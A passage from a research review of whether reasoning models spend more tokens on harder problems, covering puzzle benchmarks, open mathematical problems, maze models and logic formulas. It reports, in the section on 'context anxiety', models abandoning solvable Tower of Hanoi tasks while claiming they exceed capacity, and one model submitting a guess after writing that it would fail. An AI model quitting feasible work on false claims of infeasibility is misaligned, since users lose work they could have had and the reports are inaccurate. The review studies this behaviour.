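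| Tokens to rewrite the list after every move | 20,160 | 81,280 | 326,400 | 5.2 million | 336 million |

If a model writes the list of moves once, the 64,000-token budget is enough for 12 disks. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) notes that the format requires the full move sequence at each step, so the text grows roughly with the square of the number of moves. A model that followed this format would run out of tokens at seven disks. In the paper's own single-response test, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at about seven or eight disks.

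The budget can't be the direct cause of the decline, though, because most responses ended long before reaching it. It could matter indirectly if a model stops early because a complete answer looks too long to fit.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) state in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that a puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where *k* is the boat's capacity. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so those with six or more pairs were impossible. A short response to an impossible puzzle isn't evidence that compute falls on hard but solvable ones. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, so impossible puzzles don't explain all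 the failures.

### Solving the puzzle in stages

To test whether answer length was the cause, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro work through Tower of Hanoi in stages, asking each time for only the next few moves from the current position. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from three to ten disks.

The model still struggled at about eight disks and above, and its total token count fell there too. But each run ended at the first mistake, so an early mistake kept the total low regardless of how much the model wrote per request.

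The total falls on a larger puzzle only if mistakes come sooner there. Suppose each request covers 10 moves and uses 1,000 tokens, and a run ends at the first failed request. Eight disks then take 26 requests and ten disks take 103. If every request succeeds 95% of the time, the average run uses 14,700 tokens with eight disks and 19,900 with ten. If the success rate fell to 70% with ten disks, the average run would use only 3,300 tokens.

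Models sometimes make mistakes sooner on larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves without a mistake with 10 disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues prefer to measure tokens per request, which also fell on the hardest puzzles. They interpret this drop partly as implicit recognition that the task is infeasible. Tokens per request depend less on when a run ends, but the end point can still affect them because later requests may take more or fewer tokens than early ones.

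When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together in a dialogue, performance was worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks, but token use stayed high. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves and went back and forth without reaching the solution. So when the model fails at this puzzle, it can use few tokens or many, depending on what ends the run.

Among solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It used the most tokens on those with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, which it also failed most often. Compute therefore rises and then falls with difficulty if difficulty means the number of pairs, but is highest on the hardest puzzles if difficulty means the failure rate.

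### A decline in one model out of three

An earlier study, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025), found a decline in only one model. It used Tents, a logic puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. No two tents may touch, and each row and column must contain a given number of tents. The study measured puzzle size by the number of cells.

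No model solved a puzzle with more than 100 cells. The token count of o3-mini peaked at about that size and then declined. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview showed no such decline. Thinking token counts were unavailable for the fourth model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but its response times did not decline either.

Estermann and Wattenhofer also report a roughly linear rise for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but those fits include only successful attempts. No attempts succeeded beyond 100 cells, so the fits can't show a decline there.

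o3-mini also had the steepest decline in the Apple study, so part of that result may be specific to o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 is harder to classify because it wrote less on the largest of Apple's puzzles but not on the largest Tents puzzles.

### Stopping because the answer looks too long

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence that models stop because they expect to run out of tokens, which the researchers call "context anxiety". They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all of which fit within the models' limits. A panel of language models then searched the reasoning for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". The researchers counted a failure as giving up if the model abandoned the task with such a claim.

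| Model | Share of failures counted as giving up |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both of which the Apple study also tested, refused nearly all the hardest problems. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up much less often than 3.7 Sonnet.

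But a model can give up without writing less. Incorrect responses with such statements used more tokens than those without. This may partly reflect difficulty, since the statements became more common as disks were added. Among correct responses, the difference was 54% after adjustment for the model and the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave up most often here, had the mildest decline in tokens in the Apple study.

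Igbinedion and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such statements. In one version, they trained it only on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on puzzles with an odd number. With seven disks, the rate of detected statements fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7% (from one problem in 30 to two). The fine-tuned model's failed attempts could now run to 38,000 tokens.

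This is good evidence that training partly determines how much a model writes on problems it can't solve. The fine-tuning changed the model's behavior on failed attempts much more than it changed which problems the model could solve.

### Open mathematical problems

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems whose answers a computer can check. The ten level 0 problems have known solutions. The rest were unsolved when the researchers collected them. Level 1 problems looked solvable with known techniques, level 2 problems seemed to require significant new insights, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. The researchers assigned the levels by their own judgement and describe them as a guide, not a precise score.

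The table gives the average output tokens per problem, in thousands. The last two columns are calculated from the four averages, and the p-value is based on all possible orders of the levels.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | ρ | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 | −1.0 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 | −1.0 | 0.08 |
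| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 | −0.8 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 | −0.4 | 0.75 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about a quarter less at level 3 than at level 0, while Kimi K2.6 wrote 8% more.

Levels 1 to 3 are the most relevant because five of the six models solved nothing there. The sixth, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved three problems at level 1. Across these levels, compute rose at every step for Kimi K2.6 and fell at every step for the other five models. GPT-5.4 Pro's average fell by nearly half.

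Output limits are an unlikely explanation here. The answer is often a short formula, so harder problems don't require longer answers, unlike in Tower of Hanoi. The open models had a cap of 128,000 tokens, about twice their averages. Repetitive loops were also rare, occurring in at most 1% of responses from each of the three open models in the table.

### Logic puzzles

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern on 21 kinds of logic puzzle, including Tents. They used five puzzles of each kind at each of four levels, so each model made 105 attempts per level. Each cell below gives the average number of tokens and the accuracy.

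| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4,154 (83.8%) | 10,180 (69.5%) | 17,274 (58.1%) | 19,862 (5.7%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 10,257 (69.5%) | 19,033 (44.8%) | 23,104 (21.0%) | 23,609 (0.0%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,695 (77.1%) | 20,633 (53.3%) | 27,038 (44.8%) | 36,787 (0.0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,602 (77.1%) | 29,714 (56.2%) | 43,751 (41.0%) | 61,307 (1.0%) |

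For all four models, compute rises with each step in difficulty (ρ = 1) while accuracy falls. Models can therefore keep writing more even as they stop solving the puzzles.

Models with perfect correlations still differed greatly in how much their compute rose at the last step. Kimi K2 wrote 40% more on the hardest level than on the one before, DeepSeek V3.2 36% more, and GPT-5 15% more. The increase was only 2% for Qwen3 235B, whose compute had almost stopped rising.

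These results contradict the Apple study less directly than they seem to, because only the hardest level is beyond the models' reach. The test covers the approach to the accuracy collapse but not what happens after it, so compute might still decline on larger puzzles. HorizonMath is a better test of what happens after the collapse because it has three levels that most of the models couldn't solve at all, although its levels are less objective.

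The tasks also differ in ways that could affect compute. A larger logic puzzle has more cells to fill in, so even a bad attempt requires more text. A model that makes no progress on an open mathematical problem can submit a guess at any time. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this on one HorizonMath problem after writing, "I'm going to fail. But I must output something."

### What four levels can establish

Even a perfect rank correlation across four levels has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so neither Gemini 3.1 Pro's perfect fall nor Kimi K2's perfect rise is significant at the 0.05 level. A one-sided test would give 1/24, or 0.042, but it is valid only if researchers predicted the direction in advance. A correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 has a two-sided p-value of 0.33, since 8 of the 24 possible orders are at least that extreme.

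This problem is easy to miss because the standard calculation gives a p-value of exactly 0 for any perfect correlation, even with four points. With four points and a correlation of 0.8, it gives 0.20. Adding a fifth level would help a lot, since a perfect order of five levels has an exact p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

Several models together provide more evidence than one. If a model's three averages came in random order, they would fall at every step from level 1 to level 3 one time in six. If the six HorizonMath models were also independent, at least five would show this pattern about once in 1,500 times. But this calculation overstates the evidence, because the pattern was chosen after seeing the data and all six models answered the same problems. If level 3 happened to contain more problems that models tend to answer with a quick guess, most models would write less there, regardless of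 how much they write on hard problems in general.

The lower limit of 0.083 on the p-value applies only when each level counts as a single point. Testing the 113 problems individually could give a much smaller p-value from the same responses. It would also show how much problems vary within a level, which matters because Wang and colleagues ran most problems only once per model. However, it wouldn't make the judgement used to set the levels more reliable.

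### How the test environment changes the trend

Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, tested eight models on the same 500 puzzles in three ways. The task is to draw a path through a grid while obeying several rules at once, such as passing through every dot and separating stones of different colours. The puzzles fall into five levels according to a score based on grid size and the number of rules.

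When the models had to give the whole path in one response, token use showed no consistent trend with difficulty. When they chose one move at a time, token use rose more clearly with difficulty, and the total was more than five times as high. When they could also take back moves, the total roughly doubled, but the trend became flatter.

Accuracy was near zero at the hardest level in all three versions. The accuracy of the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, fell from 64% at the easiest level to 3.4% at the hardest when it answered in one response, and from 52% to 1.1% when it moved step by step. People solved 98% of the puzzles.

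Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that models "fail to scale reasoning effort with difficulty", but this depends on how effort is measured. In the step-by-step version, models used more tokens on harder puzzles, though their paths barely got longer. When models can't take back moves, path length equals the number of moves, so they must mostly have written more per move.

Two other 2026 benchmarks show no sign of a decline, although neither tests for one directly. *GIM* (2026) covers questions that combine several kinds of thinking and reports that token use grows "monotonically and approximately exponentially" with difficulty. But it averages over all models, which could hide a decline in some of them, and it fits the data with a curve that cannot rise and then fall.

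*TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and compared the hardest quarter of the tasks with the easiest quarter. Stronger models used relatively more compute on the hardest tasks, while weaker ones used almost the same amount on both. The weaker models' similar averages could mean that their compute stays flat as difficulty increases, or that it rises and then falls.

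### Failed and successful runs

The average token count also depends on the mix of failed and successful runs, which changes as questions get harder. On HorizonMath, failed runs were longer for every model with published figures. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 tokens when it was right and 63,000 when it was wrong.

At level 0 of HorizonMath, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved three of the ten problems. Its successes averaged 24,700 tokens and its failures 79,100, for an overall average of 62,800. At level 3 every run failed, and the average was 54,800. Compute therefore fell by 13% over all runs but by 31% over failed runs. Leaving out the successes changes ρ from −0.8 to −1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 0.2 to −0.8 for GLM 5.1. The changing mix of successes and failures makes the decline on HorizonMath look smaller than it is among failed runs, so it can't be the cause.

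The same effect could hide a decline in the length of failed runs on the logic puzzles. Qwen3 235B solved 21% of the puzzles at the "human normal" level and averaged 23,104 tokens across all runs. At the hardest level it solved none and averaged 23,609. If its correct runs at the normal level averaged less than about 21,200 tokens, its failed runs there averaged more than 23,609. Failed runs would then have been shorter at the hardest level, even though the overall average rose.

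That seems likely, since it only requires failed runs to be about 11% longer than correct ones at the normal level. On HorizonMath, the gap was at least 34% for every model. GPT-5's failed runs also got shorter if its correct runs at the normal level averaged less than about 14,500 tokens, which is plausible. For the same to hold for Kimi K2, its failed runs would have to be about 3.5 times as long as its correct ones, so its rise is probably real.

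### Giving up or learned habits

Wang and colleagues suggest that models give up on lines of reasoning more quickly when a problem is hard. They counted phrases that signal a change of strategy in the reasoning of three open models. From level 0 to level 3, switches per 1,000 tokens rose from 1.16 to 1.81 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1.04 to 3.00 for GLM 5.1 and from 1.45 to 3.41 for Kimi K2.6.

Multiplying these rates by the average token counts gives a rough number of switches per problem, which rises from about 73 to 99 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from about 86 to 219 for Kimi K2.6. So the models dropped each approach sooner but tried more approaches in total. Faster switching alone can't explain the decline in tokens, because Kimi K2.6 switched most often and was the only model that wrote more at level 3 than at any other level.

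Behavior learned in training explains the differences between models better. Kimi K2 also had the largest rise on the logic puzzles, o3-mini wrote less on the largest puzzles in two separate studies, and fine-tuning changed how GPT-OSS-20B behaved when it failed. The task also matters. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote more on logic puzzles it couldn't solve, while its successor, V4 Pro, wrote less on the hardest mathematical problems.

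## Do tokens track difficulty, or the length and familiarity of the problem?

Harder questions usually differ from easier ones in other ways. A Tents puzzle with 100 cells takes more text to describe than one with 25, and a Tower of Hanoi with ten disks has more moves to write down than one with five. Hard questions are also often less like the ones in a model's training data. Any of these differences could make a model write more, and a Spearman correlation between difficulty and tokens can't separate their effects from the effect of difficulty itself.

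Suppose a model always writes three tokens for every token in the prompt. If the prompts at four difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest, have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, the model writes 300, 600, 900 and 1,200. Then ρ is 1, even though difficulty has no effect on how much the model writes. It would write just as much for an easy question with an equally long prompt.

The rising curve in *GIM* shows input and output tokens combined, so it would rise somewhat if the harder questions just had longer prompts.

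Longer prompts can also shorten reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared the same problems with and without irrelevant text in the prompt, and the models' reasoning was shorter when the text was included. Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned the extra text only briefly, as something that didn't matter, and showed no sign of confusion. Prompt length can therefore hide a rise in compute with difficulty, as well as make one appear where there is none.

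LoRe-Mono mostly avoids this problem, but every repetition adds a step to write out, so the benchmark can't separate difficulty from the amount of writing a question requires.

### Mazes like and unlike the training data

To test the effect of familiarity, Palod and colleagues trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch, which gave them complete control over its training data. They used 500,000 mazes on 30-by-30 grids, each with a record of how the A\* algorithm solved it, followed by the solution.

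A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps to the goal. The estimate ignores walls. When A\* reaches the goal, it has found a shortest path. The record lists every cell that A\* considers or explores, so its length measures the search effort. In one printed example, the goal is four steps away with no walls in between, and the record has 25 entries.

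Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes, so each had a single route between any two cells. On new mazes of this kind, the length of the model's reasoning correlated with the length of A\*'s record. On mazes with loops, generated by a method from an earlier project called Searchformer, the correlation disappeared. On open grids, which are very easy for A\*, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and often wrote far too much. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem needs.

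The close match on familiar mazes doesn't show that the model adapts its effort to the problem. The researchers trained it to copy A\*'s records, and a good copy has about the right length either way.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, give correlations for this model and for a second one trained on Searchformer-style mazes.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Pearson | Spearman |
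| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson | Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wilson | Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wilson | All five kinds | 0.008 | 0.413 |
| Searchformer-style | All five kinds | 0.197 | 0.509 |

The two coefficients differ so much because of the runs that reach the 32,000-token limit. Suppose 100 mazes have A\* records of 40, 80, 120 and so on up to 4,000 tokens. A model writes exactly as many tokens as the record has on 99 of them, but writes 32,000 on the 50th. The Spearman correlation is 0.98, because one maze moves up 50 places in the token ranking and 50 others move down one place each. The Pearson correlation is only 0.36, because the single long run accounts for most of the variance in tokens. These values are close to those in the first row of the table, so a few runs that reach the limit could explain that row.

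Long runs probably also explain part of the gap between 0.197 and 0.509, though a Spearman correlation of 0.509 means the order is often wrong too. Valmeekam and colleagues write that there is "no real correlation" in the combined data. That fits the Pearson values better than the Spearman ones, which show a moderate tendency toward longer outputs on mazes that need more search. The combined figures also mix different kinds of maze, so they can hide a nearly perfect relationship on one kind and none on another.

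It's less clear that unfamiliarity itself breaks the relationship. The relationship vanished on the Searchformer-style mazes, but the model trained on Wilson mazes also solved none of these, compared with 80% of new Wilson mazes. Unfamiliar mazes that the model can solve would be a more informative test. It solved 83% of mazes from Kruskal's algorithm, which, like Wilson mazes, have a single route between any two cells, and 54% of mazes from a third method that makes long corridors. A separate correlation for each of these would show whether length follows search effort on new kinds of maze when the model can still solve them.

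A problem can be unfamiliar because of its difficulty. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model only on mazes whose A\* records had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. The model solved 68% of new mazes in that range and 73% of easier ones. Accuracy fell to 35% on mazes with records of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and to 16% on those with 4,000 to 4,500. The sharp drop beyond the training range suggests that these mazes were hard for the model partly because it had not been trained on any that needed so much search.

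The same study shows that written reasoning can help a model even when it doesn't match the problem. The researchers paired every training maze with the record of a different maze, so the record's length was unrelated to the maze it accompanied. The resulting model solved 83% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 10% for a model trained without records.

### Do the maze results apply to large models?

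Most of the same researchers argue that they do. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), they point out that nobody can check a large model's reasoning against a known algorithm, which is why they study small ones. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew longer during training, and they object to treating this as a sign that it was learning to think. They say its training method spreads the reward for an answer evenly over the tokens, which encourages longer responses. This could explain why a model writes more in general, but not why it would write more on harder questions.

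The maze results may not carry over to large reasoning models. The maze model was trained on a single task by copying an algorithm, while a large reasoning model is trained on many kinds of problem and usually gets further training on its own attempts. Distilled models, such as the four DeepSeek models in the LoRe-Mono test, are closer to the maze model because they were trained to copy a larger model's written reasoning. The maze results show that the length of a model's reasoning can follow difficulty almost perfectly on familiar problems and not at all on unfamiliar ones, but they don't show how often this happens in large models.

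Familiarity affects how many tokens at least one large model uses. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 common and rare versions of the same tasks. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for any shift, but some shifts are much more common in ordinary text. o1 used far more tokens on the rare version of both this task and one about acronyms. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text.

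This effect doesn't always show up in accuracy. When the answers were likely pieces of text, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions, even where it used many more tokens on the rare one. The two ciphers take the same number of steps, so by that measure o1 breaks the rule that equally complex questions get equal compute. But the rare cipher may be harder for the model, which would make the extra tokens appropriate.

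Familiarity may also explain some very long responses to easy questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on comparative illusions, which are sentences that sound fine but make no sense, such as "More students have read the book than I have". The model reasoned for longer about these than about control sentences, as one would expect if length followed difficulty. But it typically wrote about 1,000 tokens even for a control sentence, and sometimes around 3,000. The researchers speculate that parsing a sentence is quite different from the mathematical reasoning R1 learned in training.

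If a benchmark's unfamiliar questions are mostly hard, familiarity will strengthen the correlation between difficulty and tokens. If the hard questions come from famous competitions and the easy ones are newly invented, familiarity could weaken the correlation or reverse it.

### Removing the effect of length

Researchers can't easily measure familiarity when they don't know the training data, but they can measure the length of a prompt. A partial rank correlation estimates how strongly difficulty and tokens go together once the influence of a third variable, such as prompt length, has gone. It combines three ordinary Spearman correlations:

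ρ(D,T | L) = (ρ(D,T) − ρ(D,L) × ρ(T,L)) / √((1 − ρ(D,L)²) × (1 − ρ(T,L)²))

Here D is difficulty, T is the number of tokens and L is prompt length. Predicting the ranks of D and T from the ranks of L with straight lines, then correlating the two sets of errors, gives the same result.

In each row of the table below, difficulty and tokens have a correlation of 0.60 before the adjustment.

| Length and difficulty | Length and tokens | Partial rank correlation |
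| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.91 |

In the third row, 0.80 × 0.75 is exactly 0.60, so prompt length can account for the whole correlation. In the last row, longer prompts go with shorter reasoning, as in *Reasoning Shift*, and the adjusted correlation is stronger than the original.

If difficulty and length put the questions in exactly the same order, the partial correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero. No calculation can then separate difficulty from length, so the researcher needs different questions.

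The adjustment can also remove real difficulty. Adding up 50 numbers is harder than adding up five because there are more numbers, which also makes the prompt longer. If tokens rise with the length of the list, the model may be adapting to difficulty even when the partial correlation is near zero. That result only means that, among lists of about the same length, the harder ones don't get more tokens.

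### Logic formulas of nearly equal length

Choosing questions that differ in difficulty but not in length avoids much of this problem. Verma (2026) did this with logic formulas in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", whose variables can be true or false. The model's task is to determine whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true.

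The main formulas come from graphs, which are points joined by lines. Each line is a variable that can be on or off. Each point is labelled odd or even, and the number of its lines that are on must match the label. If all three corners of a triangle are labelled odd, their counts must add up to an odd total. But each line that is on is counted at two corners, so the total must be even, and no setting works. All of Verma's graph formulas contain a contradiction of this kind.

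Each graph is either a ladder or an expander. A ladder has two rails joined by rungs. An expander is so well connected that you can't split it into large pieces without cutting many lines. Standard solvers can prove the contradiction quickly for a ladder, but for an expander the shortest proof in the kind of logic they use grows exponentially with the graph's size. Verma measured difficulty by counting conflicts, the dead ends that the solver Glucose runs into.

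On formulas with about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had 51 times as many conflicts on average for expanders as for ladders. Yet both have nearly the same number of clauses per variable (about 2.67) and at most three variables in a clause. The larger expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

But the 51-fold gap doesn't apply to most of the formulas the models attempted. Verma measured the models' accuracy on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because accuracy approached its floor on larger ones. At 12 to 24 variables, the gap in conflicts was only about 3.5-fold.

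The study's main reasoning model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion parameters). With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 8,385 tokens for expanders and 9,998 for ladders, so it wrote more on the formulas that were easier for the solver. A second test used larger formulas and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The medians were 19,976 for expanders and 17,889 for ladders, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

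Among the expander formulas in the first test, conflicts and tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.33, which fell to −0.01 after Verma controlled for the number of clauses. Among formulas of a single size, the correlation was also near zero at 18 variables (−0.01) and 24 variables (0.04). It was 0.48 at 12 variables, but that isn't significant after correcting for testing three sizes. So Nemotron seems to write more on the harder expanders because they are longer.

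Random formulas with about six clauses per variable were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose, but Nemotron reached the token limit on all 28 that it answered in the first test, and it got only about 4% right. We don't know how much it would have written without a limit. These formulas also have more than twice as many clauses as an expander with the same number of variables, so their length might explain the long responses better than their difficulty for Glucose does.

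Verma also tested three models that aren't trained to reason at length, and none of them wrote more on expanders than on ladders. Their two strongest correlations between conflicts and tokens, −0.58 and −0.61, were both for ladders. Conflicts and clauses rank the ladder formulas identically, so the partial correlation is undefined and the raw correlations can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

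A model's accuracy can depend more on how a formula is written than on its logic. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in well-known formulas about fitting too many pigeons into too few holes, which changes neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof. Of the three models tested, Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 7% accuracy, while Llama 4 hardly changed. A familiar layout may therefore make a hard formula easy for one model but not for another, though this test measured accuracy rather than tokens.

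### What the solver's effort leaves out

Verma notes several limits to these results. Only one reasoning model gave enough usable answers. A second, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave no readable verdict 73% of the time. The number of conflicts depends on the solver and isn't the length of the shortest proof. Expanders and ladders also differ as text, since a ladder has a few shorter clauses at its corners. A model can also guess the right verdict without proving anything. Finally, the study can't show whether the model used its tokens well, because it didn't test the same formulas at different levels of effort.

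The solver's conflicts are also a poor measure of difficulty for a model that can use the argument about the triangle, which works for any of these graphs. Such a model only has to work out which points require an odd number, count them, and check whether the count is odd. This takes about as much work for an expander as for a ladder of the same size, and the work grows with the number of clauses. The length of the formula is therefore a better measure of difficulty for this model, and controlling for length removes the differences in difficulty that the model faces.

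Verma scored only the verdicts, so the results don't show whether Nemotron used this shortcut. If it did, its similar token counts for the two shapes would be a sign of good reasoning. The study gives good evidence that token counts don't track one solver's effort, but much weaker evidence that they don't track how difficult the formula is for the model.

### Harder rules with the same amount of data

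*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) kept the size of the problem fixed and found that a harder rule did lead to longer responses. It gave models a table of trials, each listing an outcome and the values of several variables, all 0 or 1. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a rule given to the model, and the model has to identify those two.

They used ten rules and 3,000 questions, with between 3 and 16 variables. DeepSeek-R1's responses got longer with more variables or trials. Two of the rules were XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two variables is 1, and XNOR, which gives 1 if both are the same. Responses were consistently longer for these two rules than for the other eight, and the gap widened as the problems grew.

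XOR takes more writing than AND because the model has to keep track of pairs of variables instead of crossing off single ones. Suppose the outcome depends on two of ten variables, which gives 45 possible pairs. In one trial, five variables are 1 and the outcome is 1. If the rule is AND, both of the variables it uses must be 1, so the model can cross off the other five variables and keep ten pairs. If the rule is XOR, one must be 1 and the other 0, which leaves 25 pairs and doesn't rule out any single variable.

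A trial with an outcome of 0 has the opposite effect, leaving 35 pairs under AND and only 20 under XOR. So XOR doesn't always rule out fewer pairs, but the remaining pairs are harder to keep track of under XOR.

DeepSeek-R1 was nearly always right whatever the rule. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning, did worse on XOR and XNOR as the number of variables grew. This suggests that these rules are harder for a model, not just that they take longer to discuss.

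The study's main advantage is that the number of variables and trials can't explain the difference between rules. But familiarity could explain some of it, because "and" and "or" are far more common in ordinary writing than XOR. Hu and colleagues also counted characters instead of tokens and included the final answer in the count, though neither choice seems likely to produce such a consistent difference.

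### Logical complexity and response length

*Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from the Laws of Reasoning, studies a wider range of logic questions. Each question gives premises and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The paper scores a question's complexity by adding up points for its logical operations, with more points for those that seem harder. "And" and "or" get 1 point each, "not" gets 2, "if... then" gets 3 and XOR gets 3.5. Each reasoning step adds 2. The final score is the square root of the total. A question with two "and"s, one "not", three "if... then"s, one XOR and four reasoning steps has a total of 24.5 and a score of about 4.9.

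Response length and complexity had a Pearson correlation of 0.652 for true statements and 0.618 for false ones, but only 0.485 for uncertain ones. Some responses to uncertain statements were very short and gave only the answer, even for complex questions, while others were long derivations with mixed results. A model can answer "uncertain" as soon as it stops finding useful steps, or it can keep looking for a proof that doesn't exist, which would explain both kinds of response. The number of steps in a proof is also a less natural measure of difficulty when no proof can settle the statement.

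These correlations don't separate complexity from prompt length, because questions with more premises tend to have higher complexity scores. The researchers controlled for the number of premises when they studied accuracy, but not when they studied response length. Among questions with about one to five premises, accuracy fell from 97% at the lowest complexity to 85% at the highest, so complexity matters for accuracy even when length is similar.

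If the number of premises had a correlation of 0.6 with both complexity and response length, controlling for it with the partial correlation formula would lower the correlation between them from 0.652 to 0.46. If both correlations were 0.8, it would fall to 0.03.

Two other features of *Logical Phase Transitions* make its results harder to apply to reasoning models. The responses had between 24 and 415 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write thousands. The researchers also chose how many points each operation adds to the complexity score partly by how well the score predicted accuracy. The score is therefore partly a measure of how often models fail, and the correlation partly shows that models wrote more on the kinds of question they got wrong.

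### Steps to write and effort to search

When length is controlled, whether models write more on harder questions depends on what makes the questions hard. In LoRe-Mono, prompts stay almost the same length as the number of repetitions grows, and nearly every model still writes more. In the XOR study, the amount of data stays the same, and DeepSeek-R1 still writes more for rules that need more bookkeeping. Prompt length can't explain either result. But when Verma varied how much a solver has to search and kept the formulas about equally long, Nemotron did not consistently write more as the search grew.

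A model may write more when its method has more steps to write out, which would explain all three results. Repeating an operation and keeping a list of pairs both add steps, but Glucose's dead ends add none unless the model searches the way Glucose does. The maze model also fits this explanation. It had learned A\*, so it wrote out A\*'s steps on familiar mazes, and the length of its output stopped tracking A\* where the method no longer worked for it.

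This explanation is tentative because the XOR evidence and the matched-formula evidence each come from a single reasoning model. It also doesn't explain o1's long responses to rare ciphers, which take the same steps as common ones and differ only in familiarity. A higher token count can therefore mean that a question has more steps, that it is unfamiliar, or both, and controlling for prompt length doesn't rule out either.

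## Does the pattern hold when difficulty was not built into the question?

In most of the tests so far, researchers built difficulty into the question by adding repetitions or disks, or by choosing formulas that take a solver longer. They can't set the difficulty of ordinary questions this way, so they have to measure it, usually by timing people or looking at how often models fail.

### Human solving time

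In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's token counts with people's response times on seven reasoning tasks, from arithmetic to visual puzzles. Within a task, questions that took people longer tended to get more tokens, with an average correlation of 0.57. Across tasks, average response time and average token count had a correlation of 0.97.

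The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven points, and the tasks differ in more than difficulty. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison with two GPT-OSS models on six of the tasks and found a correlation of about 0.89. Arithmetic took the fewest tokens and judgements about short everyday scenarios took the most. But the scenarios are also longer than the arithmetic problems, so text length could explain part of the correlation between tasks.

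Hu and Wang summarize three published criticisms of the 2025 study. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Hu argued that the written reasoning may help a model reach its answer without recording the computation behind it. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that the model wrote long reasoning for "2 + 2", and concluded that it may have learned how much to write instead of adjusting its effort to the problem.

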